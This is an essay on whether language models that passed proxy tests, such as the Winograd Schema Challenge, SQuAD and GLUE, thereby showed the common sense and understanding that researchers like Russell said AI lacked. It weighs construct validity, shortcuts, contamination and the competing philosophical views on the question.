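# Passed tests and missing abilities: what it showed when AI systems passed the tests set for gaps in machine intelligence

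## What was said to be missing, and the tests that stood in for it

Few people have trouble reading the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." Here "it" means the trophy. If "large" is replaced with "small", "it" means the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both versions, so a reader seems to need some knowledge of trophies, suitcases and how one thing fits inside another. For much of the 2010s, computers did little better than guess at sentences like this one, and many AI researchers took that failure as a sign that machines lacked common sense.

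Researchers said that AI lacked several abilities it needed for human-level intelligence, including common sense. Nobody can measure common sense directly, so researchers built tests that were easy to score and used the score as a substitute measure. Language models are programs that learn from very large bodies of text by predicting the next word. Within a few years of their arrival, they matched or came close to people on many of these tests. Researchers still disagree about what those results showed.

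The trophy sentence comes from the computer scientist Hector Levesque, who proposed a test made of such pairs in 2010. He named it the Winograd Schema Challenge, after an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis. Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern helped him develop the test, and both later co-wrote a review of its history, *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022). According to the paper, it still seemed reasonable in 2011 to suppose that any program that could resolve these pronouns would need commonsense knowledge, as people do.

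### One list of gaps

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, gave one of the clearest lists of what AI was missing. He argued that more money, more data and faster computers would not produce human-level AI without conceptual breakthroughs, and he described four. He thought a few more might turn up once researchers had made those, "but not very many more".

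Russell began with language and common sense. Programs of the time could pick simple facts out of plainly worded sentences, but could not build complex knowledge from a text or reason through a long chain of information from several sources. Russell's example of what they could not do was to read every document available at the end of 1973 and work out, with reasons, how the impeachment process against President Nixon would probably end. The problem is partly circular, because reading requires knowledge and most knowledge comes from reading. NELL, a program at Carnegie Mellon University, read English web pages from 2010 to 2018 and collected over 120 million beliefs, but had confidence in only 3 percent of them.

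The next ability said to be missing was the cumulative learning of concepts and theories. Physicists could detect gravitational waves from two colliding black holes in 2015 because earlier generations had handed down concepts such as mass, field and relativity. Learning systems in 2019 worked mostly from raw data and had no effective way to form new concepts, accumulate them and use them to learn more. People also had to tell them which data mattered, for example that the day of the week helps predict traffic on a bridge but is irrelevant to black holes.

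Russell's third gap, which he considered the most important, was the discovery of actions. People plan at many levels at once, from pressing a key to finishing a doctorate, which he estimated takes a trillion elementary actions. Programs could already plan this way if someone gave them the levels, but they could not invent the levels themselves. He asked for a robot that starts out knowing only that it can send currents to its motors and discovers for itself that standing up is useful.

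The last missing ability was managing one's own thinking. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, ran millions or billions of computations for each move, all of the same kind. Lee probably used only a few thousand, but of many kinds, such as splitting the board into regions, setting a goal for a group of stones, and ruling out whole classes of moves. Russell wrote that nobody knew how to organize such a mixture in a machine.

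Russell set no pass mark for any of the four. Under language, he mentioned Project Aristo, an effort at the Allen Institute for AI to build programs that pass school science exams, and quoted a fourth-grade question about the best surface for a roller-skate race (gravel, sand, blacktop or grass). Under actions, he cited a DeepMind result on the video game Quake III as possible progress, but admitted he was not completely sure what its main claim meant. He did not mention Winograd schemas in that discussion.

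Other people supplied the tests, mostly for language and common sense. These included Levesque's pronoun problems, SQuAD, a 2016 Stanford test in which a program finds the stretch of text that answers a question, and GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018. Kocijan and colleagues mention a collection of 157 commonsense benchmarks (a benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule). No test of comparable standing existed for the discovery of actions or the management of thinking. The nearest candidate for cumulative learning was ARC-AGI, François Chollet's series of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. But each puzzle is separate from the others, so a good score shows little about whether knowledge builds up over time. The record of passed tests therefore bears mostly on one of Russell's four items, language and common sense.

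Even for language, Russell's wording was hard to turn into a score. In getAbstract's *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, an interview about the book, he asked for systems capable of "real, rather than superficial, understanding of human language", but did not say what result would distinguish the two. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he still found current systems' understanding of language "brittle and often parrot-like", and again did not name a test that would change his mind.

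In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) named the ingredients they thought machines needed: an intuitive grasp of physics and of other minds, causal models of the world, the ability to build new ideas from old parts, and the ability to get better at learning. They also proposed two challenges, one on handwritten characters and one on the video game Frostbite. When the same people write the list and the tests, later readers can at least check what they were prepared to count as progress. Readers can't check this for Russell's list, because different people built the tests and had no agreement with those who named the gap.

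### From an ability to a score

*Operationalization* is the choice of a concrete task and a pass mark for judging an abstract ability. The result is a *proxy test*, an easily scored task that stands in for an ability that is hard to measure directly. In Levesque's test, the task was to identify what a pronoun refers to. The test used one sentence from each pair, picked at random, so that a program following a fixed rule, such as always choosing the nearest noun, would be right only half the time. The test's makers expected people to score close to 100% and set the same pass mark for any machine said to be at human level.

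Several researchers suggested in 2013 that a program should also explain each answer. The test's makers left explanations out because they saw no clear way to grade them, and Kocijan and colleagues concede that this made a good score weaker evidence. This trade-off is common, since a multiple-choice answer takes no judgement to mark but reveals little about how the program arrived at it.

Researchers usually set the pass mark by reference to a *human baseline*, the score of the people they compare the machine with. That score depends on who took the test and under what conditions, so it is less reliable than it looks. The dates and scores below, all from Kocijan and colleagues, cover the Winograd schemas and two tests derived from them.

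| Test | Year set | Human score | System score and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Winograd schemas | 2010–11 | 92.1% in one study, 86.5% in another | 90.1%, November 2019 |
| Winograd sentences in GLUE | 2018 | 96.1% | 89.0%, June 2019 |
| WinoGrande, a much larger set by crowd workers | 2020 | 94% | 91.2%, 2021 |

Whether a machine had reached the human baseline on the original schemas by the end of 2019 depends on which study the baseline comes from. The study with the lower figure gave it in a footnote and did not describe its method. The test was meant to distinguish guessing, which scores near 50%, from a score near 95%, and by late 2019 the best systems were plainly at the upper end. But a claim that they had matched people on the test was partly a judgement about how close a score had to be to count.

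A high score doesn't show that the test measured the right thing. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named for. Psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in 1955 for traits that nobody can observe directly. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) points out that AI benchmarks raise the same worry because they measure abstract qualities indirectly, whereas a ruler does not. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. About 78% of the articles defined what they set out to measure, and nearly half of those definitions were contested. About 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and only 32% compared the results with a human baseline. These benchmarks date from 2018 to 2024, well after Levesque's, so the problem persisted as the field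 gained experience.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes two ways a test can fail to measure the ability it is meant to measure. First, it can leave out part of the ability. The Winograd sentences touch on space, objects and social life, but hardly at all on crafts or farming, and only one of them involves reasoning about what one person believes about another's beliefs. Second, something irrelevant can raise or lower the score. A capable model may fail a benchmark that requires an awkward answer format, but the more common worry is that a model without the ability may pass.

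One irrelevant influence is the *shortcut* (also called an artifact), a pattern in the test items that gives the right answer without the ability being tested. Levesque anticipated this and ruled out sentences such as "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together in ordinary text. Some schemas with shortcuts still got through. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house, and the owner must get "it" repaired in one version and removed in the other. People often write about repairing roofs and seldom about repairing trees, so a program that only counts how often words appear together can choose correctly.

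*Contamination* is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data, and it can affect even well-made items. For instance, six examples in one set of training sentences for pronoun problems reappear in very similar form in the Winograd collection. Bean and colleagues think contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith. They add that when many researchers work to raise the score on a popular benchmark, the methods that survive are those suited to that task, which in effect also contaminates the benchmark.

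### Why an exam for people may not be an exam for machines

All of this applies to exams for people too, yet people trust those exams, mostly with good reason. A driving test covers only a few streets on one afternoon, but it works because a person who can handle those streets can nearly always handle others.

Part of the explanation is that people who do well at one kind of mental task tend to do well at others. Psychologists model this pattern with a general factor, *g*, above the separate abilities. A person's score on a reasoning test therefore also gives some information about their memory and speed. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) recommends starting from this account of human abilities when testing language models, since people will understand the word "reasoning" in its human sense anyway. Freiesleben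 grants that machine abilities may turn out to be organized differently. Russell had given two examples unlike any person: a search engine, which remembers very well but cannot plan at all, and a chess program, which plans very well but cannot remember at all.

A separate reason concerns mistakes within a single ability. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that people misunderstand things in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions will expose the error. Let *f*\* be the correct interpretation of a concept, meaning a rule that sorts every possible example into valid and invalid, and let *F*ₕ be the set of interpretations that people might hold. A good exam is built around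 a *keystone* set, which is a smallest set of questions such that anyone who holds an interpretation in *F*ₕ and answers them all correctly must hold *f*\*.

Let *F*ₗ be the set of interpretations that a language model might hold. The exam works for models as it does for people if *F*ₗ is the same as *F*ₕ, or at least if no wrong interpretation in *F*ₗ passes the exam. But if *F*ₗ contains a misreading that no person would hold and that gives the right answers on the keystone questions, a model can pass with the concept still wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues found cases that fit this description in all seven models they tested, including GPT-4o, which explained a rhyme scheme correctly and then failed to write a verse in it. Those models are old, and their failure rates are weak evidence about current ones. The argument does not depend on the rates, though. A tester who gives a model an exam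 designed for people has to assume that the exam will also catch the model's misreadings.

### The inference from passing to having

The reasoning that led from a passed test to a claimed ability usually went unstated. Written out, it runs:

1. Whatever has common sense passes this test.
2. This system passed the test.
3. So this system has common sense.

As it stands, this argument is invalid because it affirms the consequent. Anyone fluent in Italian can order dinner in Rome, but so can a tourist with a phrasebook, so ordering dinner doesn't prove fluency. The opening premise does support the conclusion that a system that fails lacks common sense, since anything with common sense would pass. People used the Winograd schemas this way when programs scored near chance, and the schemas were a good test for that purpose, at least as long as programs weren't failing for some irrelevant reason.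 The trouble started when people concluded that a system that passed must have common sense.

The argument is valid only if we add the premise that nothing without common sense passes the test. This premise can have exceptions, since a pass is still strong evidence if systems that lack common sense hardly ever pass. But it is an empirical claim, and it can be true of one group of test-takers and false of another. It is often close to true of people, for the reasons above, but someone has to show that it holds for machines. Kocijan and colleagues remark that those who propose a proxy test rarely give a solid argument for the link between the test and what it is meant to measure.

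*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) states the principle that stronger claims need more evidence. A test score alone is enough to support the claim that a system resolves the pronouns in Winograd sentences. The claim that it understands pronouns in ordinary prose needs much more evidence, and the claim that it has common sense needs more still. The makers of the Winograd challenge had hoped for a further step, from common sense to intelligent behavior in general.

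Researchers have interpreted the passed tests in three ways, which differ over the unstated premise that a system needed the missing ability to pass. Some hold that this premise was close enough to true, and that models passed because they had gained the ability, or a good part of it. Others hold that it was false, and that the tests measured something narrower, which a system could have without common sense or understanding. Still others hold that the critics themselves treated the tests as proof of the ability while machines were failing them, then changed the standard once machines began to pass.

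## The view that passing the tests showed the ability

Peter Norvig wrote the field's standard textbook with Russell, but by 2023 he held a very different view of what AI still lacked. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, he and Agüera y Arcas argued that models such as ChatGPT had already achieved the most important parts of general intelligence. They compared these models with ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable by later standards but already general-purpose. They granted that the models invented court cases and got simple sums wrong, but regarded these as faults in a general system, which need not be good at everything.

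Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) made a stronger claim in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*. The lead author, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, said in an article by Johnson for their university, "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs [large language models] do too". The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further still, arguing that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" with beliefs and desires (quoted in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, 2026).

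Nobody has to accept all of that to think that the passed tests showed some common sense and understanding of language.

### An ability as reliable success

On the *dispositional* account, an ability is a stable tendency to succeed over a range of tasks. Someone can swim, roughly speaking, if she would stay afloat and get somewhere if she tried, however her nervous system manages it. If this account is right, a system that reliably succeeds at a range of tasks calling for common sense has common sense over that range, and there is no further question about whether it "really" does.

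Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, define ability for language models. In their short version, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". The full definition is relative to an operationalization, which supplies the questions and the rule for marking them. A model has the ability to do a task if, under some set of background conditions (such as the wording of the prompt and the method of picking an answer), its output is reliably correct across the questions when the best explanation of that output is that the model is directed at doing the task.

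"Trying" here doesn't imply that the model has a will. Harding and Sharadin test whether a model is trying by changing the input. The output should change if the change is relevant to the task and stay the same if it isn't. Suppose a model answers "57" to "What is 23 + 34?" If it is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, and asking for "the sum of" the two numbers shouldn't. Now suppose the user first tells the model to reply "57" to everything. The answer to the original question is still correct, but it stays at 57 when 23 becomes 24, so the model wasn't adding.

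Their other example is Kevin, who sorts Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake. If he has memorized the labels of these particular vases, his score is no evidence that he can detect forgeries. The same is true if he sorts the vases by condition and the forgeries happen to be the battered ones. But if he had a rule of thumb that gave the right answer for every vase, Harding and Sharadin would say that he can detect forgeries by using it. So on their account, even a crude shortcut is a problem only if it stops working somewhere in the range.

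Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, also reject the assumption that a model lacks real competence whenever it solves a problem differently from people. They call this assumption *mechanistic chauvinism*. A model that has learned a general procedure for addition can add, even if no person adds that way, whereas a huge table of memorized sums can't, because it has no answer for a sum outside the table.

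The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised the case of a complete table in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post about the *Nature* article. He wrote that a large enough table could answer anything a person might type, and that nobody would call it intelligent. This is a good objection to defining intelligence by behavior. Millière and Rathkopf's reason for excluding tables doesn't apply to a complete one, and Harding and Sharadin's remark about Kevin suggests that they would have to credit it with the ability. The objection is weaker against the claim about the tests, because a complete table would be too big to build. Maudlin replies that language models prove that an unintelligent system with generally good outputs needn't be so big, but this assumes the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

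### The evidence people accept from one another

Chen and colleagues point out that we infer other people's understanding from "behaviour, conversation and problem-solving", without looking inside their heads, and they ask us to judge machines the same way. If there is as much evidence of understanding for a model as for a person, anyone who credits only the person needs to give a reason for the difference.

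They sort the evidence into three levels of difficulty. According to Johnson, the lowest covers basic literacy and adequate conversation, the next covers gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest covers revolutionary discoveries. The best models had reached the lower two by early 2026, and few people ever reach the highest. Johnson also reports a March 2025 Turing test in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they correctly identified the actual humans.

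Maudlin answers that what we already know about the one producing the answers is a relevant difference. A shopper can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but she ought to look harder if she knows the shop also stocks good imitations. In the same way, knowing that a human brain produced an answer is part of the evidence that the answer came from understanding.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig concede much of this. They write that someone who passes a law exam can usually handle related questions and tasks, whereas developers often tune a model narrowly to the types of question on the exam. The comparison with people is therefore weak when it rests on one test. It gets stronger as the evidence becomes more varied, because each new kind of task rules out some ways a system could succeed without the ability. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that no single test is definitive.

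### Many tests, one system

Earlier AI programs each did one job. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, diagnosed bacterial infections, and IBM's Deep Blue played chess. Engineers built each program for its task, so its success was little evidence of any other ability. Language models learn to predict text, and the same model can then translate, summarize, write programs and answer questions on almost any subject. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig give most weight to tasks that a user makes up on the spot. For instance, a user can define "equiantonyms" as opposites with the same number of letters and ask for examples.

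A shortcut usually works only on a particular set of questions. Knowing that people write more often about repairing roofs than about repairing trees helps with one Winograd sentence but not with a science exam. A system that passed dozens of unrelated tests by shortcuts would need a different shortcut for each. If nobody built the system for those tests, a shared ability seems the simpler explanation for its passing them.

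This argument has two problems. First, "nobody built it for those tests" is only partly true. Around 2019, researchers usually *fine-tuned* a model before testing it, meaning they trained it further on examples of the one task. Later models needed less of this, but they learned from so much of the web that contamination is hard to rule out. Second, the shared cause could be something less than the ability. Very good knowledge of which words tend to go together might raise scores on many language tests at once.

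In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations. They described invented languages to several models in plain English, without any sample output, and chose rules that often made familiar word patterns misleading. They collected 50 answers per rule from each of five models, including GPT-4o and a version of Llama with no training in following instructions. For each rule, at least one model clearly followed it, and for most rules, most of the models did. Performance was uneven, though a few answers to hard translation tasks matched the key exactly.

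That is strong evidence against the claim that such models can only reuse surface patterns, but it doesn't show that they passed any particular test by understanding the sentences. Zimmerman and colleagues call their result an existence proof, and they warn that a model can succeed on a benchmark that doesn't measure the ability it is meant to measure.

### Failures that went away

Critics have often named something that language models couldn't do, and later models of much the same design have then done it. People who hold this view conclude that the failures were limits of particular models and not of the approach. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, showed how researchers had missed this by citing the failures of old, small models as if they applied to current ones.

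Bowman's clearest case concerns SQuAD, the reading test. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang added text to its passages that misled the programs of the time but not people. Researchers kept citing this result for years, and in 2020 one prominent paper used it to support a claim about "current deep learning systems". Bowman collected later models' scores on the same altered passages, measured in F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words.

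| Model | Year | Original SQuAD | Harder altered set | Easier altered set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

Errors on both altered sets fell by about half in two years, so the 2017 figures were a poor guide to the models of 2020. But the alteration still lowered scores. On the harder set, the drop was 42 points for ReasoNet, 23 for BERT and 20 for XLNet, so nearly all of the improvement came with the switch to BERT. Bowman knew of no results from newer models on this data.

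Bowman found a starker contrast in the Winograd sentences included in SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE. BERT scored slightly below chance on them, while DeBERTa, a later model with a nearly identical architecture, reached 96%. Yet researchers kept studying BERT. Bowman sampled ten papers analyzing models of this kind from a 2021 conference. Five studied only BERT, and none studied a model released after the summer of 2019. Anyone surveying that literature would have been comparing the successes of new systems with the weaknesses of old ones.

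Bowman also objected to how researchers cited tests made up of questions that some model had already got wrong. That model scores zero on such a test by construction, and similar models will do badly whatever their ability. Since people disagree about some questions, one could even build such a test on which a careful person would score zero. He asked anyone reporting a failure to say what kind of model had failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether someone had designed the test to trick it.

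The habit continued after his paper. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined 18,574 papers from 2022 to 2026 that tested language models. The typical paper used models well behind the best available at the time, and the gap was growing. Its size is uncertain because most papers didn't say when they had run their tests. Among the 746 scored papers that did, the gap was only about a third as large. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half of the abstracts stated their conclusions about "AI" in general. They add that a finding from an older model isn't necessarily wrong, since a newer model might fail in the same way.

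A recent model's failure can also mislead, because the test conditions may hide an ability. Millière and Rathkopf give an example from WinoGrande, a large set of Winograd-like sentences. Someone making lamps out of glow sticks and jars needs larger jars because something was "too big", and the model has to say what. The model was experimental and could vary how many times it repeated its internal computation before answering. It favored the jars after a few repetitions and the glow sticks, the correct answer, after more.

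Harding and Sharadin's definition of an ability requires only that the model succeed under some set of conditions, so no finite number of failures can strictly prove that the ability is missing. They do rule out the worst abuse of this definition by not counting prompts that give away the answer. Still, anyone who blames a failure on the conditions ought to say under which conditions the model would succeed.

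### Success over which range?

The main objection to this view is that "reliable success" means nothing until someone specifies the tasks. Harding and Sharadin build this into their definition by making every ability relative to an operationalization. If Kevin worked for an auctioneer who showed him only vases he had memorized, he would be good at that job but still lack the general skill. Similarly, a model that had memorized the Winograd sentences would be able to resolve them, and the dispositional account doesn't by itself determine whether those are the tasks that matter.

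Those who think that general intelligence has arrived differ on the range of tasks it must cover. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claim competence at "pretty much any information task" that people can do, provided that someone can pose it in language and measure the result. The last condition leaves out tasks that are hard to score, and that difficulty was the reason for using proxy tests. Chen and colleagues include almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, but exclude control of a body. The philosopher Daniel Story, also commenting on Daily Nous, found this "shifty", since humans can control a body. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post replying to the *Nature* article, treats intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so general intelligence has arrived in one sense and not in another.

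Harding and Sharadin would often choose the range by the intended use. That works well for choosing a product, but Russell and others who listed the gaps weren't describing a product, so the fairest range for judging their claims is probably the one they described. Resolving a pronoun is a very small part of what Russell's Nixon example called for. Over that range, the passed tests can show at most that models had gained part of what he said was missing.

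Some critics want more than a passed test. Gary Marcus, for example, holds that a robust AI needs machinery for manipulating symbols. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reply that a test should be enough whatever is inside the system, "and if it is not, the test should be amended". This is reasonable, but it means that a pass settles the matter only if the test was well constructed, and that critics may change a test when they can show what was wrong with it. Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, was not persuaded, and likened the announcement of AGI to Marvin Minsky's apparent belief in the 1960s that a summer's work would solve computer vision.

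### What the view predicts

If the models passed because they had the ability, they should also pass altered versions of the tests. By Harding and Sharadin's check, changing "large" to "small" in the trophy sentence should change the answer, but replacing the trophy and the suitcase with a cello and a van should not. A model should do about as well on sentences written after its training ended as on the published ones. Harder versions may lower its score, but they should lower people's scores too.

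The view can still be right if altering a test lowers a model's score but not people's, provided the test conditions caused the drop. If they did, clearer instructions or more computation should restore the score without training on the altered items, and later models should do better even on unpublished alterations. A large drop that persisted through several generations of models and under every reasonable set of conditions would be strong evidence against the view. So would a drop that disappeared only after developers had trained on that particular alteration, and came back with the next one.

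## The view that the tests measured something narrower

Davis and Morgenstern, who helped make the Winograd Schema Challenge, had hoped that any program able to pass it would have common sense. When programs did pass, the two researchers decided that the test had been at fault. In a review written with Vid Kocijan, Thomas Lukasiewicz and Gary Marcus, they say that the problems were natural for people and easy to score, but did not adequately test commonsense reasoning.

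Marcus's agreement is unsurprising because he was already a well-known critic of language models. Agreement from Davis, who wrote most of the schemas, and Morgenstern is more significant because they were giving up a claim of their own.

### Early warnings

Several researchers had warned the test's makers years before any program did much better than chance. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that engineers would look for "clever tricks that will allow computers to solve this very narrow type" of problem. He thought Winograd's sentence was a great example but only one kind among thousands, and that nobody would take on the deeper question of understanding for the sake of a prize. That April, Ed Hovy told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve the challenge, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he built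 the first program that did much better than chance.

Craig Boutilier, who heard Morgenstern present the challenge at a conference in 2012, asked whether its makers would be convinced that a system was intelligent if they knew only that it had passed. In 2013, Charles Ortiz and others asked for explanations as well as answers. At a 2015 workshop, Dan Weld argued that researchers would learn to game any narrow test without making real progress.

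These five gave their warnings before machines passed the test, so they weren't finding fault with it only in hindsight. But the warnings prove less than Kocijan and colleagues suggest when they write that all five "turned out to be correct". They gathered the warnings after machines had passed, and they don't report how many other researchers had expected the test to hold up. Hofstadter also expected tricks aimed at the challenge itself, but the programs that solved it were language models trained on general text, usually with some fine-tuning on similar sentences. The warnings also can't settle whether those models passed without understanding, which is the point in dispute.

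### Where the test fell short

Kocijan and colleagues draw four lessons. Researchers should be cautious with proxy tests, because the gap between the test and the ability may be wide. They shouldn't assume that a machine must do a task the way people do. They should write test items that cover as much of the ability as possible. They should also expect some conflict between making a test easy to score and making it definitive.

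These lessons combine three faults that have different remedies. One is the shortcut, such as people's tendency to write about repaired roofs more often than repaired trees. Shortcuts are defects in particular test items, so a test's makers can in principle find and replace those items.

The items also cover too little of the ability. The Winograd sentences always name what the pronoun refers to, but ordinary speakers often don't. In "I went to the hospital but they sent me home", no earlier word names who "they" are. The sentences leave out moral questions, such as how to share scarce resources. More items would help, and Kocijan and colleagues concede that a language model able to solve the existing schemas could probably solve others on the missing topics.

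They are more worried about missing *uses* of the same knowledge. Someone who knows why the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase can also plan how to load a van, follow a film in which people pack a box, or see that an article is too long for its word limit. A model fine-tuned on pronouns may use its knowledge of containers only to resolve pronouns, and testing it on more pronoun sentences would not reveal this.

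The remaining fault is in the reasoning behind the test. Its makers saw that people use common sense to resolve these pronouns and assumed that a machine would have to do the same, which Kocijan and colleagues now call a mistake. Replacing bad items can't fix this, because a method that uses no common sense might still solve a set of sentences with no bad items in it.

Even if this last criticism is right and a machine can resolve pronouns without common sense, a machine that passes may still have it. Harding and Sharadin would say that an unusual method is fine as long as it works over the whole range of tasks. As evidence that the models lacked common sense, Kocijan and colleagues point to the models' many nonsensical answers. Those answers date from around the launch of ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to models released since. Their argument against the test doesn't depend on this evidence,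 though, and would hold even if later models had common sense.

### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a careful version of the complete table that Maudlin later raised against claims of general intelligence. Block imagined a machine that takes part in typed conversations lasting up to an hour. People can type only so fast, so the number of possible conversations is finite. Programmers go through them all and store every one in which the machine's side is sensible. Each time the judge types something, the machine looks for a stored conversation that begins with the whole exchange so far and prints the next line.

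The machine would converse as sensibly as its programmers, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking beforehand. He concluded that whether behavior is intelligent depends on the process that produces it as well as on the behavior.

Nobody could build Block's machine, because it would have to store more conversations than there are particles in the universe. Block knew this and replied that he was arguing about what intelligence is. As with Maudlin's table, the size matters more for claims about real systems.

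The objection about size doesn't apply when the test is a fixed list of questions. The most commonly used version of the Winograd collection has 273 sentences, so a table with 273 entries would get a perfect score. Contamination can unintentionally give a model part of such a table. New questions would expose a table, but not a shortcut that works on most questions of that type. Many methods fall between looking up answers and understanding sentences, and a score alone doesn't distinguish between them.

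### Are other benchmarks any better?

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that the problem is general, not specific to one test such as the Winograd challenge. They object to researchers treating a few influential benchmarks as milestones toward flexible, general AI. Their main examples are ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and GLUE, the set of language tasks.

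Their title comes from a children's book in which Grover, a *Sesame Street* character, visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the whole wide world. The rooms follow odd categories, and one holds carrots. At the end Grover opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors. Raji and colleagues think a benchmark of general ability is like this museum. Its makers choose some tasks more or less arbitrarily, then present the collection as if it stood for all the rest.

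A poll of a thousand voters can predict an election because the pollster draws them at random from a known population. A test can likewise leave things out, but only if its makers say what population of tasks it represents and sample from that population properly. Bean and colleagues found that the makers of benchmarks seldom do both.

They started with 46,114 papers from six major conferences and searched the titles and abstracts for benchmarks of language models, which left 2,189. A language model, GPT-4o mini, screened these down to 522. The 29 experts then read those papers, kept 445, and answered a fixed list of questions about what each benchmark was supposed to measure, which tasks it used, how it was scored and what its makers claimed. About 12% of the benchmarks took all their items from data that happened to be at hand, and another 27% took some of them that way.

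| Feature | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Random sampling of items, at least in part | 17.1% |
| Complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Exact matching of answers, at least in part | 81.3% |
| Statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Comparison with benchmarks of similar abilities | 35.2% |

Bean and colleagues use the AIME, an American mathematics competition, as an example of how convenient data can mislead. The competition doesn't allow calculators, so its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on AIME problems therefore wouldn't predict how well it handles large numbers.

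The counts are approximate. Second readers checked 46 of the papers, and their agreement with the first readers was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also left out benchmarks that companies published without going through a conference. A poorly justified test may still be good, so the figures mostly show how rarely anyone had checked whether the tests were good.

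Bean and colleagues also think a benchmark can measure something real but narrower than its name suggests. They judge GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, to be a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics, though contamination has probably raised scores. They doubt that the same score measures logical reasoning.

### Why benchmarks were useful anyway

The field made a lot of progress by chasing benchmarks, which is odd if they are this weak. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*. Hardt accepts most of the usual criticisms. He attributes the success to benchmarks ranking models well, even though the scores themselves don't carry over from one dataset to another.

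The evidence comes from image recognition, where models that did better on ImageNet usually did better elsewhere too. Researchers built a dataset, ImageNot, from noisy web material and made it as unlike ImageNet as they could. When they trained the main models of the period on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

This is a real defense of benchmarks, but it doesn't justify inferring common sense from a passed test. A ranking shows which of two models is better, but both might lack the ability. The claim that a model passed is a claim about its score, and Hardt says scores don't replicate.

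Hardt also thinks that language models have made rankings less reliable. Nobody outside the company that built a model knows what it saw in training, so a worse model may score higher because its training prepared it better for the test. He suggests fine-tuning every model on the same practice material before comparing them, to even out these differences in preparation. Rankings that combine many tests have another problem, because adding a weak model can change the order of the models at the top. The introduction to Quanta Magazine's interview with him, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), says he considers benchmarks "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable".

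### What would count as evidence?

Kocijan and colleagues doubt that any large set of "bite-sized" questions of one simple type could adequately test common sense. Someone can always collect similar questions, train a system on them and get a high score. This makes it seem that no success could count against the view, so it matters what its supporters would accept as evidence of common sense.

They suggest longer tasks with less rigid scoring. A system might read a long document and answer open questions in its own words, or carry out a new task from spoken or written instructions. An examiner might also question it and follow up on whatever looked weak. They advise asking about concrete things, such as a pot knocked off a counter, because the systems of the time made more obvious mistakes about these than about abstract subjects like machine consciousness.

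Models have already partly met some of these demands. Zimmerman and colleagues described invented languages to their models. These were new tasks with written instructions, and the models often followed the rules. Anyone who accepts Kocijan and colleagues' proposal should count this as some evidence of the ability, even if the results were uneven.

The drawback of open answers is that someone has to read each one and decide whether it is good, and two readers may disagree. This probably explains why such tests were so rare. Of the 48 tasks labelled "common sense" in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, Kocijan and colleagues found only one that allowed free-form answers. They found none among 56 other text benchmarks.

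Using a language model to mark answers saves less human marking than one might hope. Hardt, writing for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, notes that these models favor their own answers. Statisticians can correct for this bias with a small number of human marks. But when the model being tested is at least as good as the one marking it, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human marks would.

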